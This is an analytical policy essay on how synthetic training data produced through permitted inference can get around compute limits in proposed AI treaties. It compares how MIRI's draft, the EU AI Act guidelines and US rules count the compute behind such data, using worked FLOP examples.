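# Generating AI training data under cover of permitted commercial inference

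## How a model's answers become training material

Several proposals for AI treaties would limit the training of new models but let companies keep running the ones they already have. Training creates a model or changes it. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing it, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a coding task. One good reason to permit inference is that banning it would shut down services people use every day.

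A language model's outputs are text that can be used to train other language models. Developers already do this openly. SKT, a South Korean telecoms company, trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), stronger open models and SKT's own models generated part of that text. So a company could serve customers within the rules for the whole life of an agreement and end up with training text for a stronger model.

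### Inference and training

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Text goes in as tokens. The chips multiply a numerical version of those tokens by one table of weights after another, and the last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Each run through the weights is called a forward pass. A thousand-token answer takes about a thousand forward passes, plus the work of processing the prompt, and none of this changes the weights.

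Training begins with the same forward pass. The text now comes from a file, so the correct next token is available at every position, and the software measures how much probability the model gave it. A backward pass then calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised that probability. An optimizer update shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into these three phases and notes that inference lacks the last two.

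Suppose a customer asks a company's model for a function that finds the days on which two hotel bookings overlap. The model first produces a reasoning trace, the written steps toward an answer. Here the trace is perhaps two thousand tokens about time zones and whether check-out day counts. The model then writes forty lines of code, which go to the customer. As is ordinary in commerce, the company logs the whole exchange so that it can bill correctly and look into complaints.

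Some months later, a script runs the forty lines of code in the log against a set of tests, and they pass. The script removes the customer's name and writes the prompt, trace and code to a new file as one training example. When another model trains on that file, the software compares the model's prediction at each position with the recorded token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Weights change only in this last step. The earlier steps are inference, followed by copying and clerical work that need no AI chip.

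### What the generated files hold

The largest category of material is rewritten text. A model receives a web page and an instruction to recast it, for example as a list of frequently asked questions, a numbered tutorial, a table with a question about it, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare such instructions, and released a corpus of 486 billion tokens called FinePhrase. An earlier project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. Most of the facts in rewritten text come from the original pages, and the model supplies the arrangement. A model can also write from only a topic, as in one branch of SKT's pipeline for A.X K2.

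Other files hold answers that have passed a check. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often tell whether a solution is right, so a developer can have a model attempt the same problem many times and discard the failures. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes advanced reasoning models generating many proofs and programs until some are good, with the good ones added to the next model's training data. For softer subjects, it suggests drafting many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping the best. This filter is looser because qualities such as originality can't be checked automatically, but it also uses more inference to produce better text.

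The file can keep more than the final answer that passed the check. If it keeps the reasoning trace, the next model trains on the method as well as the result. With agents, the record also includes every command the model issued and what came back. SKT reports that it substantially increased the share of such tool-use records for A.X K2. Models can also produce the exercises. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, cites Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and the rubrics for marking them.

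All of this is distillation in the broad sense: one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Epoch AI uses the word more narrowly, for cases where the student copies the teacher's logits instead of its finished text. Text records only the token the teacher picked at each position, whereas logits record how probable every alternative was, so they carry far more information but take up far more space. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes distilling one student from more than ten specialist teachers over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Writing out the full logits was impractical, even to disk, so the engineers kept each teacher's last internal state in a buffer and rebuilt the logits from it when the student needed them.

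### Rollouts, which go stale

Reinforcement learning uses generated data differently. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which the system scores and then learns from. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, lay out the loop. The current model makes several attempts at each task in a batch. A checker, or another model, gives each attempt a reward. In the common method called GRPO, the software compares each reward with the average for the same task, and the update makes the better-than-average attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. The changed model then produces the next batch of attempts. (If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the comparison comes out at zero and that task contributes nothing, though the chips have done all the generating.)

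A developer has to train on rollouts soon after generating them, because each score measures an attempt against what the model was doing at the time. After enough updates the model no longer writes that way, and the old scores have little bearing on what it writes now. The update formula can correct for some drift by comparing the token probabilities of the old and new versions, and many systems let generation run slightly ahead of training to avoid idle chips, but the gap has to stay small. Among the methods that Gholipour and colleagues survey, LlamaRL works with rollouts one update old, and Rollout Replay discards anything older than ten steps.

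Distillation can also run as a loop. In DeepSeek's version, the student model generates text and the teacher models supply the probabilities they assign to it, so the training data again depends on the student's latest weights.

An agreement on training has to deal with both reinforcement learning and stored synthetic data. Reinforcement learning includes weight updates, so a rule about changing weights covers the whole activity, or at least part of it. A file of rewritten pages or checked solutions isn't tied to a particular student model or training date. Reinforcement learning output can also become stored training data, though not the reverse. A successful rollout is useless to its original loop after a few dozen updates, but with its score removed it is still a worked solution that a later model can train on like any other text.

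### Counting the operations

Regulators write compute limits in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. For a model with N active parameters and a text of T tokens:

Generation compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives both figures. In a forward pass, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 operations. The backward pass adds 4 more because it needs two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the weights and another to find how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the previous layer.

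N counts only the active weights, meaning those a token passes through, because many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few. Both rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a large model of typical proportions, this computation equals all the rest at around 64,000 tokens in training, so the rules underestimate the total for very long reasoning traces.

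*ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the training rule to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Niklaus and colleagues generated the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the first rule. The true figure is higher because the generator also had to process the original web pages, and each input token takes the same 2N FLOP as each output token.

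When teacher and student are the same size, generating a text takes a third as many operations as training on it once. They are often not the same size. The accounting in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) adds forward-only generation by a 70-billion-parameter model to the training of an 8-billion-parameter one. By the rules of thumb, each token there costs 140 billion FLOP to generate and 48 billion to train on, so nearly three quarters of the work happens before training starts. (If the student goes over the file again, it pays the 48 again but not the 140.)

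Filtering raises the first figure further, because T in the generation rule has to count every token the model wrote, including those later discarded. If a developer keeps a fraction *k* of the output, the generation compute per kept token is 2N/*k*. Generation therefore takes as much compute as a single training pass for a model of the same size if the developer keeps one answer in three, and more than three times as much if it keeps one in ten. Gholipour and colleagues make the related point that selecting good rollouts afterwards cannot recover the compute already used to generate them. Choosing the questions well can reduce the compute needed. MoPPS, a method in their survey, predicts which problems will be instructive and so needs 75 to 79 per cent fewer rollouts.

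How much model-generated material contributes to a finished model varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pre-training (the long first stage of training, on a very large body of text), and calls this a relatively extreme case.

For a reinforcement learning loop in which the student model has N parameters, *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts 2N operations per token for generation, 2N for recomputing the probabilities and 6N for the update. A teacher that scores the text adds twice its own parameter count per token. Generation is therefore a fifth of the student's operations, but it can take most of the time because tokens are generated one after another and fast attempts wait for slow ones. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements from about 70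 to over 90 per cent of each step, although their own smaller tests gave 49 and 58 per cent. Generation would therefore make up a much smaller share of the loop under a rule written in FLOP than under one written in chip-hours.

### Why the chips show no purpose

A model uses the same weights and does the same multiplications to produce the same tokens, whether its answer goes to a customer or into a training file. The only difference is where the software sends the tokens after the chip has produced them.

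Current engineering increases the overlap between generating training data and serving customers. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts often run on the same inference software that companies use to serve customers, such as vLLM and SGLang, and one system in their survey, ROSE, uses customer-serving chips when they are idle. DeepSeek generates its rollouts with the same compressed weights that it deploys online, so that the model behaves identically in both settings. Its rollout service also logs each token as soon as the model produces it, which is good practice even for a company with no wish to hoard outputs, because it lets an interrupted job resume.

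Researchers have become fairly good at distinguishing training from inference from the outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single AI chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns the pattern of declared inference and flags anything else, including disguised training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, showed on simulated data that training across many synchronised chips causes a regular fluctuation in a whole building's power draw, which serving customers does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests watching for weights that keep changing in memory, and warns against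 relying on numerical precision, since some developers also train at low precision.

These methods all classify work by type. Generating a training corpus is inference, so an operator who declares it as inference is telling the truth, and even a perfect detector would let it through. The arithmetic is the same as when serving customers, but traffic and scheduling may offer clues. For example, a developer making rollouts has the whole batch of tasks at the start, while customers send requests at times of their own choosing. The operator can partly rearrange these patterns, however.

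In the hotel-booking case, the company sold the answer and later trained on its own copy, so there is no second computation to find. The company may decide to train on its logs a year after generating them, in which case even the most intrusive inspection at the time of generation could not have found an intention to do so.

### Four answers

An agreement that permits inference therefore also permits making training material, unless it adds a rule to prevent that. The proposals differ over where to put the rule.

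There are four ways to deal with training data generated through permitted inference. The first is to limit only the runs that change a model and accept that the data will exist. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters and bans such runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model). It notes that controls on inference would need more invasive measures. The second is to count the compute that made the data towards the limit on the model that trains on it. The EU's AI Act does this, according to Epoch AI, and the now-revoked US executive order on AI did not. The third is to record what permitted models produce so that a verifier can check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*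 (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every cable in and out of a data centre that take a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data passing through. The fourth is to limit companies or the chips themselves instead of tracking the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews tools such as chip registries, hardware caps and supply controls, and warns that distillation offers a way around thresholds on training compute.

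## The case for limiting only the runs that change a model

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an example of a treaty that the United States and China might lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI far beyond human ability while letting people keep using existing models. It works mainly by capping the size of training runs and leaves ordinary inference alone. The July 2026 conference version keeps the same limits. The proposal is therefore a good test of how far that approach can go.

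### What the draft limits

Article II's definition of a training run, as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play among its examples. Post-training is any run that comes after a model's pre-training, and all further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. The rules depend on the size of the run:

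| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or oversight |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for any training | Ban |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit on post-training is lower because many strong models already exist. MIRI estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them.

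Owners must also keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in a monitored facility. By MIRI's arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small run but would struggle to do a banned pre-training run. (It would reach the 10²³ limit on post-training in about ten weeks.)

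### Why the limit falls on training

The basic argument is that stored data, even a disk full of excellent worked solutions, makes no model more capable until someone trains on it. If a verifier can reliably stop the training run, it doesn't need to know what is on every disk.

Training is also easier to control than data generation, because anyone with a downloaded model can have it write training data. MIRI concedes that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but thinks an agreement can stop large modifications to them. Enforcing a ban on generating data would require policing that use. It would also require distinguishing a company's training corpus from its customer logs, which may be the same file.

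Another argument for limiting only these runs is that the limit would be easier to verify. In its notes to Article VII, the MIRI draft argues that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. With the algorithms of 2025, training chips have to exchange far more data with one another than inference chips do, so inspectors could make large training runs impractical by requiring slow cables between groups of chips. No similar physical limit would block answers meant for a training file while allowing answers meant for customers. A verifier would have to look at the answers or follow where they go, which would mean handling private conversations and company code. Militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres.

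A developer can also estimate training compute before the run begins. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limits on capability would be better in principle, but that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, which may be too late.

MIRI says an agreement has to control inference as well as training if a model can cause catastrophic harm through inference alone or can automate much of AI research. In its August 2025 draft, MIRI judged that existing models didn't obviously meet that condition. Models have become much more capable since, and MIRI mentions anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up development inside AI companies. An agreement that has to monitor inference for this reason loses much of the saving that made a training-only rule attractive. Inspectors would already be monitoring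 inference, so asking them to record which outputs go into training files would be a smaller extra step.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether compute thresholds should cover only pre-training or also post-training and inference. MIRI's earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrated on pre-training but said that future agreements might need to focus on post-training and inference.

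### Rollouts inside the definition, stored text outside it

The draft names reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, so the compute that produces its rollouts arguably counts towards the limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, points out that the update formula assumes the rollouts come from the model in training, which supports this reading.

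Generating rollouts and training on them may happen on different chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can use up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference, and that processed more than 80 million rollouts over twelve jobs. If an operator declared only the first group as the training run, about four fifths of the chips would pass as ordinary inference. The draft gives a verifier good grounds to object, but it doesn't specify which forward passes to count.

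Measured in FLOP, this ambiguity is fairly small, since generation accounts for only about a fifth of the loop's operations. The treatment of stored text makes a much bigger difference.

Suppose a developer has a pre-agreement model with 100 billion active parameters. The developer has it attempt a large set of hard problems and keeps one attempt in ten, which leaves about 1.6 million correct solutions of ten thousand tokens each, or 16 billion tokens. By the rules of thumb, generating the attempts takes 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, and training the same model once on the solutions takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

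If all this happens inside a declared reinforcement learning or self-play loop, the total is about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than four times the reporting threshold. If the developer first generates the solutions as permitted inference and trains on them the following year, the only training run uses just under 10²² FLOP. The developer then doesn't have to report the run, disclose the data or seek approval. Articles II and IV don't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together, so the developer could perhaps repeat this with new problems.

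Article I commits governments not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and Article II extends "dangerous AI activities" to precursor steps. But both provisions rely on later articles to specify what they cover, and those articles contain no rule on producing data. A verifier could reasonably argue that a deliberately built corpus is a precursor step, but because the draft does not settle the point, it would have to win that argument in a dispute.

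Some cases are hard to classify. A developer might generate data for three months, train on it for a week and then repeat. This could be seen as iterative self-play with long pauses or as two permitted activities done in alternation. Distillation is also hard to classify, because a teacher model that scores the student's text during training is probably part of the run, while the same teacher writing text a month earlier is not.

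### What an inspector could learn

Developers face much stricter rules for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Before such a run starts, the developer's government must give the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which administers the agreement, all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff get supervised access to the data and can ask for any other document about the run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not take data away.

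An inspector with this access could estimate what share of the data looks generated and count those tokens. Much generated text has a recognisable form, such as a problem followed by a long reasoning trace and a test result, or a record of an agent's commands. The inspector could then guess the teacher's size and use the 2 × N × T rule to calculate a minimum for the generation compute. The true figure could be many times higher, because discarded attempts don't appear in the data.

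An inspector couldn't reliably tell from the data alone which model wrote it, when, or whether a customer had paid for it. The draft doesn't require a provenance record, but an inspector could ask for one and refuse the run if the answer was poor. This is a strength of the position, because a corpus can go unseen for years, but a developer has to show it to two rival governments before using it in a large run.

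The inspectors also need to know that the chips trained on the declared data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a check in which the verifier picks two neighbouring snapshots of the model at random and reruns the training between them. It warns of ways to cheat, including "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. It also notes that one of the methods it discusses doesn't apply when the data is generated during the run, as in online reinforcement learning. For that method at least, a stored corpus is easier to check than rollouts, even though only the rollouts clearly fall under the definition of training.

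Runs above 10²² FLOP must also keep to a whitelist of techniques. MIRI explains that these runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, while a newer algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. The whitelist should work well against a new kind of optimizer, for example. It does little about generated data, because having a model attempt problems and keeping the answers that pass a test was already common practice by 2025, so an old technique can produce entirely new data. Inspectors are also supposed to check the training code, but the code that generated the data ran earlier and somewhere else.

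The CTB could write a stricter list that leaves out training on model-written text altogether or allows only text from before the agreement. Either rule would close most of the gap above 10²² FLOP without anyone monitoring inference. But the first would exclude a lot of harmless training, because developers now use so much synthetic data, and the second would require a way to date text.

### Better data under a fixed limit

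The main objection to this approach is that FLOP measure the amount of training but not the quality of the data. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on carefully checked solutions may produce a more capable model than a larger run on ordinary web pages. If several years of permitted inference produced data good enough to cut the compute needed by nine tenths, a legal run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one that once took 10²⁵ FLOP.

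MIRI acknowledges that FLOP track capability only roughly, and gives better data as one reason. It also notes that scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute) assume data of fixed quality. It calls its threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough for superintelligence with "pre-agreement algorithms and pre-agreement data quality". Permitted inference changes data quality while the agreement is in force.

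The limits leave some room for better training data when a model is trained from scratch. The ban on new training starts below the frontier of 2025, so better data first has to lift a new model to the level of models that people may already use. A student that merely catches up with its teacher adds little danger. This margin doesn't help with post-training, which can start from the strongest existing model. The developer with 1.6 million solutions is already at the frontier and needs only a modest improvement to pass it.

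Another reply is to lower the thresholds. The CTB can test finished models to see whether a given amount of compute produces more capability than before, and its Director-General can tighten a limit at once if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, approves it. Each member has a veto, so a government whose companies had built up large corpora could block a change that would make those corpora useless. The tests also cover only declared runs, and runs below 10²² FLOP don't have to be declared.

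Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and assessed which would still work as the compute needed for a violation fell. They expect monitoring of declared facilities and tracking of new chips to keep working, though at greater cost, but they expect efforts to find hidden facilities to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public survey, which looked only for large sites, located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

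By MIRI's figures, sixteen unmonitored H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks, so if the CTB cut the general limit to 10²³, it would have to cut the permitted cluster size too. MIRI already thinks that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The CTB could therefore lower the threshold to make up for a moderate improvement in data, but it couldn't do so many times.

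The remaining reply is to restrict research, but whether that covers data generation depends on the wording. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" explicitly includes data generation. It also excludes methods that don't change a trained model's weights, such as prompting, although developers usually generate data by prompting a trained model. Article VIII doesn't use the defined term in its list of restricted research. The list covers improvements to training methods that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required, and training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds.

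A much better way of generating data would probably fall under the first of these. MIRI evidently intends something like that, since it writes of "illicit algorithm or data research" and says the agreement limits improvements in data quality to some extent. The clause on evasion might cover a method designed to move compute from the training run into the data. The CTB's Research Controls division could also name data generation, subject to the usual vetoes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the research rules are necessary because large training runs aren't the only source of rapid gains.

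All of these rules are about finding new methods. A company could run a 2025 data recipe on permitted chips for another three years and end up with a much larger corpus without doing any research.

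## The case for counting the compute that made the data

One way to deal with such a corpus is to add the compute that generated it to the total for any model that trains on it. Companies could still run their existing models as much as they liked, but they could no longer make room for more training by moving compute out of the training run and into generating data.

The European Union already has a rule like this, although it triggers safety duties and not a ban.

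### The European rule

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity standards. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, includes synthetic data generation in this total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning.

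The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, it has to count the forward passes that generated the data, including those that produced data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the 10.

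Providers can leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public material. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, the training of reward models (which score outputs during reinforcement learning), and failed experiments in generating data. Estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent, and providers should document their assumptions. This wider count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For other models, the Commission uses "training compute" to mean compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights.

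The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set August 2026 as the date it would start using fines to enforce the Act's duties on these models.

The Commission kept the requirement to track synthetic data despite industry objections to the draft guidelines. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop it, arguing that a generated dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix in full and that nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the part that does.

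### A technical study that draws the line elsewhere

The Commission's Joint Research Centre also published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts who disagree with the Commission about stored data. For doubtful cases, the study proposes counting compute if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training.

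AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only training would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the generation too, because the positions suited the system's skill at the time and would lose much of their value for another model. They would also count the compute a teacher model uses to supply probabilities to a student model.

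They would not count the compute used to generate reusable text, because any developer could train any model on that text, as with a collection of human writing. They also point out that it is hard to audit a dataset for synthetic text and guess which model wrote it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting that compute.

This puts the line roughly where the MIRI draft arguably puts it, with rollouts counted and stored text not counted. The test is tidy, but it depends on whether other developers could use the data, which has little to do with how much the data improves this model. Erben and colleagues were also designing a tool to help regulators pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and they think an error of a factor of two hardly matters for that purpose. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20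 per cent of the total. Under a ban, though, an error of a factor of two can decide whether a run is legal.

### American definitions

American rules have mostly ignored the compute used to generate training data. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

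In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Companies would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A model generating data isn't learning from it, so generation would have fallen outside the definition. The proposal rested on President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI.

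The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an export control, came closer to creating the gap deliberately. It would have let approved data centres abroad fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training, and it expressly left inference unrestricted. An operator could have combined capped fine-tuning with unlimited generated data. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports.

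New York tried a different approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's text of the original bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains the consequence: a student of a frontier model was itself a frontier model if producing it took more than $5 million of compute. A regulator applying this rule had to know who the teacher was, but didn't have to count a single generated token. (A teacher and student of the same size would have escaped it.)

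The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's amended text counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reinforcement learning may include rollouts, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Cooley presents the change as part of a general alignment with California, so the clause's removal is weak evidence that lawmakers considered it and found it unworkable.

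### What a narrow sum leaves out

Epoch AI argues that sums of pre-training and post-training compute are becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers do more and more of the relevant work elsewhere. Distillation uses compute in three places: the teacher's training, the teacher's generation and the student's training. Policies typically count only the last. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute that had trained the teacher. (Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation too.)

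Counting the compute that generated the data only partly solves the problem, because a FLOP spent at one stage can improve a model far more than a FLOP spent at another. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, which scored 48 and 77 per cent on a hard science test. The improvement came from longer thinking time and extra reasoning training, which probably used less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. Nobody has a good way to convert generation compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. A combined total is therefore still a rough measure of capability, but it is harder to lower by moving work from training to generation.

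In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) are mainly concerned with making the accounting hard to game. They propose that developers count everything they spend on a model, including making the dataset, training a teacher model and pursuing branches they later abandon. Their cautionary example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without counting the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from.

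Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, and leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the data. In return, developers would have to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Money and compute would have separate limits, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, generating text with a model instead of paying human writers saves money but takes a great deal of compute.

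### A worked example

Suppose an agreement caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does. A developer uses a teacher model with 50 billion active parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for generation, this takes 2 × 50 billion × 2 trillion = 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer filters the text and keeps a quarter of it, 500 billion tokens. It then makes one training pass over those tokens with an existing model of 30 billion active parameters, which takes 6 × 30 billion × 500 billion = 9 × 10²² FLOP.

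Whether this is legal depends on what goes into the sum. The last row assumes that the teacher originally trained on 10 trillion tokens.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Under 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 9 × 10²² | Yes |
| Also generating the text it trained on | 1.4 × 10²³ | No |
| Also generating the discarded text | 2.9 × 10²³ | No |
| Also training the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

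The European Commission's method gives the total in the third row, which is nearly three times the limit. Even a 30 per cent error in the developer's favour would leave it at twice the limit. Erben and colleagues would count only the first row. But if the same teacher supplied its probabilities for those 500 billion tokens during training, they would also count the teacher's 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would put the run over the limit.

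The developer could still do a smaller project. Each training token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate (counting the three discarded for every one kept) and 1.8 × 10¹¹ to train on. A combined limit of 10²³ FLOP therefore allows about 170 billion tokens, against about 560 billion if only training counts. Using a teacher with 10 billion active parameters instead of 50 billion would raise the combined figure to about 385 billion. So the rule most restricts developers who use large teachers and strict filters, which seems right if those make the best data, but it would also push developers to look for small models that write nearly as well.

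### Hard cases

In the example, discarded samples account for 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half the total. The Commission's reason for counting them is sound, since there would be no selection without rejects. The burden would fall mostly on developers working in mathematics and programming, who can reject most of what they generate and would have to keep a tally of the text they had deleted. Developers could also stretch the exemption for failed experiments. A developer could try ten ways of prompting the teacher, train on the output of the best, and describe the other nine as experiments. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used for all ten.

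Using one corpus to train several models raises the problem of double counting. The Commission's guidelines don't provide for dividing the compute that generated the corpus, so the natural reading is that all of it counts toward each model. The figures for ten models would then add up to far more compute than anyone used, and the burden would fall mostly on companies that build families of models. But dividing the compute would be worse. If the developer in the example trained twenty students, each one's share of the generation would fall to 10²² FLOP and each total would come down to exactly 10²³. The developer could then discard nineteen of the students, and the remaining one would be no less capable for having a lower total. Counting the full amount toward each model is therefore the better rule for a limit on individual models, though a national compute budget should count each FLOP once.

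A developer can still count the generation compute when a model trains on only part of a dataset. It can divide that compute by the number of tokens that survived the filter, which gives the 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token above, and multiply by the number of those tokens the model trained on. This requires keeping generated text labelled as it moves through the pipeline, which mostly takes good bookkeeping for new corpora but may be impossible for old ones.

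A buyer of training data may not know how much compute the seller used to make it. Casper and colleagues would count the compute behind purchased data and queries to other companies' models, and let the buyer estimate it from context and market prices. Erben and colleagues find the same difficulty in measurement, since logs from a developer's own chips don't cover work done through another company's interface. Small developers would be affected most, because they buy data that larger developers make themselves, and a seller may not want to disclose the size of its model. A treaty could require sellers to attach a compute figure to each dataset, but its accounts would then depend on sellers in every country.

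Downloaded data is an even harder case. Casper and colleagues exempt free, open resources because their history is often unknown and anyone can use them anyway. They suggest an exception for material that the developer released in, say, the previous six months, so that nobody can avoid counting the compute behind a dataset by publishing it first. The European Commission's exemption for public data has no such exception. The reasoning for exempting open resources also suits a treaty poorly if the treaty is meant to limit the capability of the strongest models. Publishing a corpus removes its owner's advantage over competitors, but everyone who trains on it still gets a better model, and the compute that produced the corpus doesn't count toward their limit. A developer could also easily wait six months under an agreement that lasts for years.

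The compute used to generate customer conversations should count if a developer later trains on them. In the hotel-booking case, the company generated the code to sell it and only later decided to train on it. This arguably puts the code outside Recital 111, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". But the Commission's instruction on non-public synthetic data has no exception for text first generated for a customer. An exemption would also let developers obtain training data without counting the compute that produced it under the agreement, and a developer could arrange for a friendly company to submit prompts that produce the data it wants.

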